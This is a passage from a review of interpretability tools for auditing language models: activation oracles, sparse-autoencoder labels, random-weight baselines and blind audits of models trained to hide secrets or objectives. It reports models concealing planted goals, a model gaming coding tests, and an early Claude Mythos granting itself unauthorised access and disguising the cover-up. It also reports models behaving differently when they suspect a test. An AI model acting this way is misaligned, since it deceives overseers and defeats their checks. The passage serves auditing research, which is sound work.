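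Both halves of the autoencoder had started as copies of the altered model, so their weights already contained what the documents had taught. The result therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder can go beyond the limits of its training data. The layer also mattered, since the output of an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned specific habits but not the general idea.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle got worse when it trained on activations from the model it had to audit. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles that differed only in which model supplied the activations.

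| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact secret word recovered |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

These figures are for models trained only on the hinting game, where the effect was clearest. With models trained to refuse questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

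The failure was specific to the word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave a low probability to "leaf" but could still identify "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A labelled probe could still recover the missing word from the oracle's activations. Removing the adapter's changes from layers 18 to 23 of the oracle partly restored its ability to name the word, so the information reached the oracle but was lost before the oracle produced its answer.

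Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the exact mechanism. The oracle may have learned to disregard the secret because the secret affected all the training activations but never helped to answer a training question. An oracle might learn to disregard a persistent hidden goal for the same reason. The study covers one base model and five words, but it's a good reason for auditors to include an oracle trained on the original model.

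A backdoor's trigger may be even harder to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model might detect its trigger without being able to describe it, in which case a tool built from that model might not describe it either. The adapters' failure to name any of 100 trigger codes is consistent with this.

### Testing a description by steering

If a description is right, changing the feature should change the output as the description predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the "rabbit" couplet from earlier, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words to match, and reconstructed one activation from the original description and another from the edited one. They steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The rhyme changed about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

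Steering like this might promote the word "mouse" whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids that problem. A prompt asked for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, without mentioning odd numbers, and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. However, the original behaviour varied with small changes to the prompt.

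*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) compared the descriptions, activations and steering effects of latents in published SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. Some latents passed every test. One of them activated on coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's answer to "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

Another latent, labelled "references to coffee", also fired on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. Here the activations and the steering agreed with each other, but the label was wrong because the latent detected the letters "coff". Similarly, a latent labelled as about Morocco responded to "morsel" and "morals". A few well-chosen words exposed both mistakes, but someone had to think of trying words like "coffin".

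Labels were also poor at telling latents apart. Five latents in one layer had different descriptions involving coffee, such as café culture or coffee's cultural significance. The researchers wrote ten terms for each description, and most of the latents didn't respond best to the terms written for them. One supposedly about climate change was active on almost 97% of tokens.

The effects of steering sometimes matched neither the label nor the activations. A latent for pigeons fired on "Racing Pigeon", but strengthening it made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird. Strengthening a tennis latent changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a low setting and to tennis at a higher one. The soccer result may mean little, because almost any disturbance might have replaced baseball with another sport. Ronge and colleagues used a fixed random seed, so they saw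 only one continuation at each setting. They also chose their examples to illustrate problems, so the study can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong.

A failed steering test is hard to interpret because the description may be wrong, the push may be too weak or too strong, or the latent may detect a concept without controlling the output. A success is more informative, especially if equally strong pushes along random directions don't produce the same result.

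### Would a network that learned nothing pass?

Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied automatic interpretation to language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They fitted SAEs to random and trained versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and had Llama 3.1 70B describe the latents. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. The scores differed more in small models.

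Descriptions of latents in random networks can be correct. Even with random weights, a word enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, so a latent can learn to fire on that word. The description "fires on the word 'because'" would then be correct and would predict new activations well, although the network had learned nothing. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, the descriptions' scores fell almost to chance.

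They looked for a difference by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires on only one token has $H = 0$, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has $H = \log 8$, or about 2.1. In trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as you'd expect if the latents became more abstract. In random models it was usually lower and didn't increase in this way. The researchers don't conclude that SAEs find nothing real in trained models, only that a high average score isn't enough to show that they do.

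The board games gave a much clearer result, because SAEs trained on chess networks with random weights could reconstruct almost nothing of the board. Recognising tokens isn't enough to pass this test, since a latent that detects a single move can't track a knight over a whole game. Abstract concepts in language models need similarly difficult tests.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This restricted SAE's latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. It also did about as well as the ordinary SAE on a test of editing one fact, such as the country a city is in, while leaving others unchanged.

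This comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears. A random direction in a large space is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so a latent can keep a similarity of 0.8 with the random direction while reaching 0.6 with the feature, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines when latents fire, which is all the interpretability score measures. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions at random values, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5). When they fixed the decoder completely, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

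These tests respond to learning, but less than people had assumed. The effect-based score that Paulo and colleagues used also separated a trained SAE from one with random weights. Any claim that a set of latents is meaningful should include such a comparison.

### Concepts without a human name

All these checks require a written description. Lisa Schut and colleagues couldn't count on having one for the unnamed AlphaZero concepts in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, so they tested the concepts another way.

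AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers took the activations along a continuation the search preferred and along ones it rejected. They then looked for a direction, with as few nonzero entries as possible, along which the preferred continuation's activations had higher values. The search's preferences determined which examples were positive and which were negative, so no person had to label them.

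They filtered the resulting directions in two ways. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero that hadn't yet learned it on positions where the concept was prominent. They kept the concept only if that version then chose the same moves as the final AlphaZero more often in new positions. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether the directions common in activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than those from human games, and kept it if they could.

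The four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for more positions of the same kind. In a final round of unfamiliar positions, all four chose AlphaZero's move more often than they had at the start.

Like automatic interpretation, this method tests predictions on new examples, but with a grandmaster in place of the language model and a set of positions in place of the description. The test works without naming the concept, but it still requires inputs that activate it. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning the particular concepts and how much from practice or a better general sense of how AlphaZero plays.

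## Do these methods help auditors find planted secrets?

In a blind audit, one group gives a model a hidden trait, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. This tests the whole process, while most tests of interpretability tools check a single step, such as whether a description fits a latent or whether a monitor reacts to a trigger.

In 2025, Sam Marks and others set up an audit of a model they had trained to try to please reward models and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), inspecting active SAE latents was one of several techniques in the audit, so the teams' success doesn't show how much the latents contributed.

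Nobody can repeat the exercise with the same people, because they now know the answer. Later studies have therefore used language models as auditors, because they can start afresh with each model and tool.

### Secrets that come up in the conversation

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it, much as Othello-GPT had to infer the board.
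- Another gives advice that suits a woman (or, in a second version, a man) and denies knowing the user's gender.
- A third follows an instruction that the prompt contains in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, and won't reveal what the instruction is.

The auditor was a smaller language model that knew what kind of secret to look for. It read one exchange with the secret-keeping model, along with the output of one tool. One of the tools was the *logit lens*, which treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and lists the tokens the model would then predict. Another was an SAE. To decide which latents to show the auditor, the researchers gave each one the score

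$$s_i = \bar f_i \,\log\frac{1}{d_i}$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the latent's average strength on the chosen tokens and $d_i$ is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which it fires. A latent with an average strength of 2 that fires on half of all tokens scores about 1.4. One with half that strength that fires on one token in 10,000 scores about 9.2, so the auditor sees the rarer latent first.

On ordinary questions, both tools usually helped the auditor guess the secret. The same readings from the original model, before it had learned any secret, generally didn't help, except on the Base64 task, where the original model could already decode some of the instructions.

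The researchers also asked the models directly for their secrets. The best methods here used only the model's text, not its internals. In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Another method has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for gender and the encoded instructions. On those two tasks, the internal tools also did better than reading the exchange alone, but by a smaller margin. None of the methods worked well for the secret words, although prefilling worked better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

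Cywiński and colleagues think the internal tools did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret. The secret then appears in the activations for only some replies.

The secret-word test by Balasubramanian and Feizi is stronger evidence for internal tools in one respect, because they withheld the model's replies and the tools couldn't simply infer the word from its hints. But the prompts asked for a hint, which makes the model more likely to use the secret word. In their gender test, the SAE did no better than chance until they kept only the latents whose descriptions mentioned gender. An auditor who didn't already suspect the secret was about gender couldn't have applied that filter.

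### Plain conversation against internal tools

AuditBench tests a wider range of behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. Before concealment training, the models trained on documents admitted to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations did so on about 9%. After the stronger of two kinds of concealment training, Sheshadri and colleagues measured rates of about 2% and 1%, respectively.

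The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It audited each model 16 times in each of 13 set-ups. An audit counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

| What the agent had besides plain chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
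| Completion of raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Generation of user messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper made the difference partly because the agent rarely used its tools. In two thirds of the audits where it could ask the model to complete raw text, it never did.

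The results for the five internal tools (SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering) depended on how the model had been trained. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations with the same concealment training. After the stronger concealment training, the agent did three to four points worse with the tools than with plain chat.

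Averaged over all 56 models, these gains and losses almost cancel. Honesty steering caused much of the loss because it often produced false confessions, which the agent then followed up. The other four tools averaged about three points above plain chat. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering helped most, while SAEs and the logit lens added little.

An SAE did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. With plain chat, the agent discovered this in one of 16 audits. With an SAE, whose active latents included ones for AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in eight. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the techniques that used a helper model.

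In other cases, the agent had useful evidence but missed its meaning. One model cheated at programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have made the connection, so AuditBench may underestimate how useful the latents are.

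### Did the prompts already activate the trait?

The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle in AuditBench all use activations from the same 50 general prompts. If a model flatters everyone, almost any prompt triggers the flattery. A tool that detects it does so without labels, but this doesn't show that the tool can find a feature that the prompts don't trigger.

In the model that opposed AI regulation, latents for regulation were active on general prompts. But the model had learned from documents describing its own behaviour, so the subject may have leaked into unrelated conversations. Average activation differences revealed fine-tuning subjects in a similar way. Such leaks are useful to auditors, but a better-hidden trait might not produce them.

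Another model praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent discover this. But when the agent had the model generate user messages, it wrote ones from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent tried similar messages, saw that the model responded differently to them, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. Like Microsoft's scanner, the agent found the trigger in text that the model had learned to produce.

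Szablewski and colleagues tested more carefully whether traits can be found without triggering them. They gave small models, with about a billion parameters each, one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. On unrelated prompts, the models showed their quirks in an average of 0.14% of replies. The researchers gave activation oracles the difference between each model's activations and the original model's on prompts that didn't trigger the quirk. Another language model guessed the quirk correctly from the oracles' answers 41.1% of the time.

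That succeeded without triggering inputs, though it required the original model. The figure is somewhat generous because the researchers used the better of two layers for each model, and an auditor wouldn't know which layer that was. They also tried SAEs but left them out of their main results because they found too little signal.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Auditors also have to make sense of behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal tools help with this. Their system runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and has Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behaviour. Claude then edits the prompt in various ways to find the cause.

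For example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function with parameters called "max" and "min". Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that the range was 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies. The parameter names had evidently misled Gemma, because the error appeared in only one of 30 replies when Claude renamed them "a" and "b".

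These experiments show whether each edit changes the behaviour, so their results can be used to test tools that examine a model's internals. A second language model reads the original exchange and predicts whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. It can query the tool up to five times. If the tool explains the behaviour, the predictions should improve. Karvonen and colleagues tried this with 1,294 edits for Gemma and three predictors.

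| Information available (scores are AUROC) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With an SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

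The tools changed between 8% and 16% of Opus's answers, so the predictors weren't ignoring them. Some of these changes were improvements. In one case, Gemma had explained an oddity in some code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, when it was a by-product of the software that had reconstructed the code. The autoencoder's descriptions kept mentioning compiler optimisation and never the reconstruction, and Opus correctly inferred that Gemma would give the same explanation if given the fragment by itself.

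In another case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

The study is narrower than a blind audit. The behaviour was already visible and the predictor only had to judge its cause, so the tools might still help auditors notice behaviour nobody has seen. The researchers also didn't let the predictor steer the model, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

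### Why planted secrets may be easier to read

Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted secret often appears as a concept that is out of place. If "gold" is active at the start of a reply and nobody has mentioned gold, the auditor has a good lead. But in the case of the miscalculated range, the cause was in the prompt, so the active parameter names would not look out of place. A list of active concepts may also include both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. The connection was explicit in the autoencoder's descriptions for three of 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour.

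If narrow fine-tuning makes secrets easy to read, other ways of training should make them harder. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by training the same quirks into models in seven ways, adjusting the training so that each model with a given quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained a second set of models to imitate the replies of the first. Guesses based on the activation oracle were right 16.3% of the time for the imitators and 41.1% of the time for the models they imitated.

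The researchers also worked quirks into a stage of the models' ordinary training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The oracle guessed these models' quirks correctly only 10.8% of the time. So its success depends heavily on how the quirk got into the model, even when the behaviour is equally common.

One possible reason is that fine-tuning data for planted quirks have an unnatural style, which leaves a mark on the model. An imitator learns from another model's ordinary-looking replies, so it doesn't pick up that mark. Narrow subject matter can't be the whole reason, because when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data, the oracle did substantially worse in only two of eight comparisons, better in two, and about the same in four.

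Cywiński and colleagues diluted their training data more and saw a clearer effect. In an early version of their study, they trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated conversations, and the internal tools looked unrealistically effective on the secret words. They then added at least ten unrelated examples for every one that taught the secret. The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell whether the extra dilution made the effect clearer.

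None of this shows whether the activations contain the cause of an ordinary behaviour. An activation might represent both the parameter names and the wrong range, while the connection between them is in the weights that turn one into the other. Finding that connection would then require tracing the computation through the model. Or the connection may be in the activations, but current tools may miss it because nobody has trained them to find it.

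In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen. If Qwen could easily use internal information about what caused its behaviour, it should have predicted better than Llama, but it didn't. The result was the same when the models were trained to make predictions about Llama instead. This suggests that the information is at least hard to access, though Qwen might learn to use it with more training.

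### Audits before release

AI companies now use internal tools on their new models, where nobody has planted a secret, so there is no known answer to check the findings against. In April 2026, Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* described what Anthropic had found in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, the model inserted code that gave it permission to edit something it shouldn't have had access to. It then removed the code and added a comment that presented the removal as harmless tidying.

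The comment looked innocent, but features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active inside the model. A tool that puts activations into words described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic also monitored the model's activations across many transcripts from its reinforcement learning. According to Transformer, Anthropic called such cover-ups extremely rare, and the examples seem to come only from earlier versions of the model.

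These readings favoured a more worrying interpretation of something the model had visibly done, rather than revealing a behaviour that had yet to appear. An auditor might also have suspected a cover-up from the actions alone. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether behaviour alone could suggest the cause in four earlier discoveries made with natural language autoencoders, including the case of English prompts that Claude had answered in Russian. They described each behaviour to older versions of Claude without giving the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers wrote the descriptions after learning the answers, which may have made the guessing easier, but the tools were apparently not the only way to arrive at these ideas.

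The most recent example is Anthropic's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with internal tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored whether the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this affect a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts met that standard, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The auditors were already looking for awareness of being tested, so they used the tools to measure a known concern, not to discover a new one.

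The figure would matter a lot for the rest of the audit, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even whether it improves or worsens it. The score also depends on connecting an internal state to a choice, and the activation-reading tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested hardly ever made such a connection explicit, though Anthropic's own tools may be better at it. A more direct check would be to suppress the model's representation of being tested, repeat the audits and count how many of its choices change.
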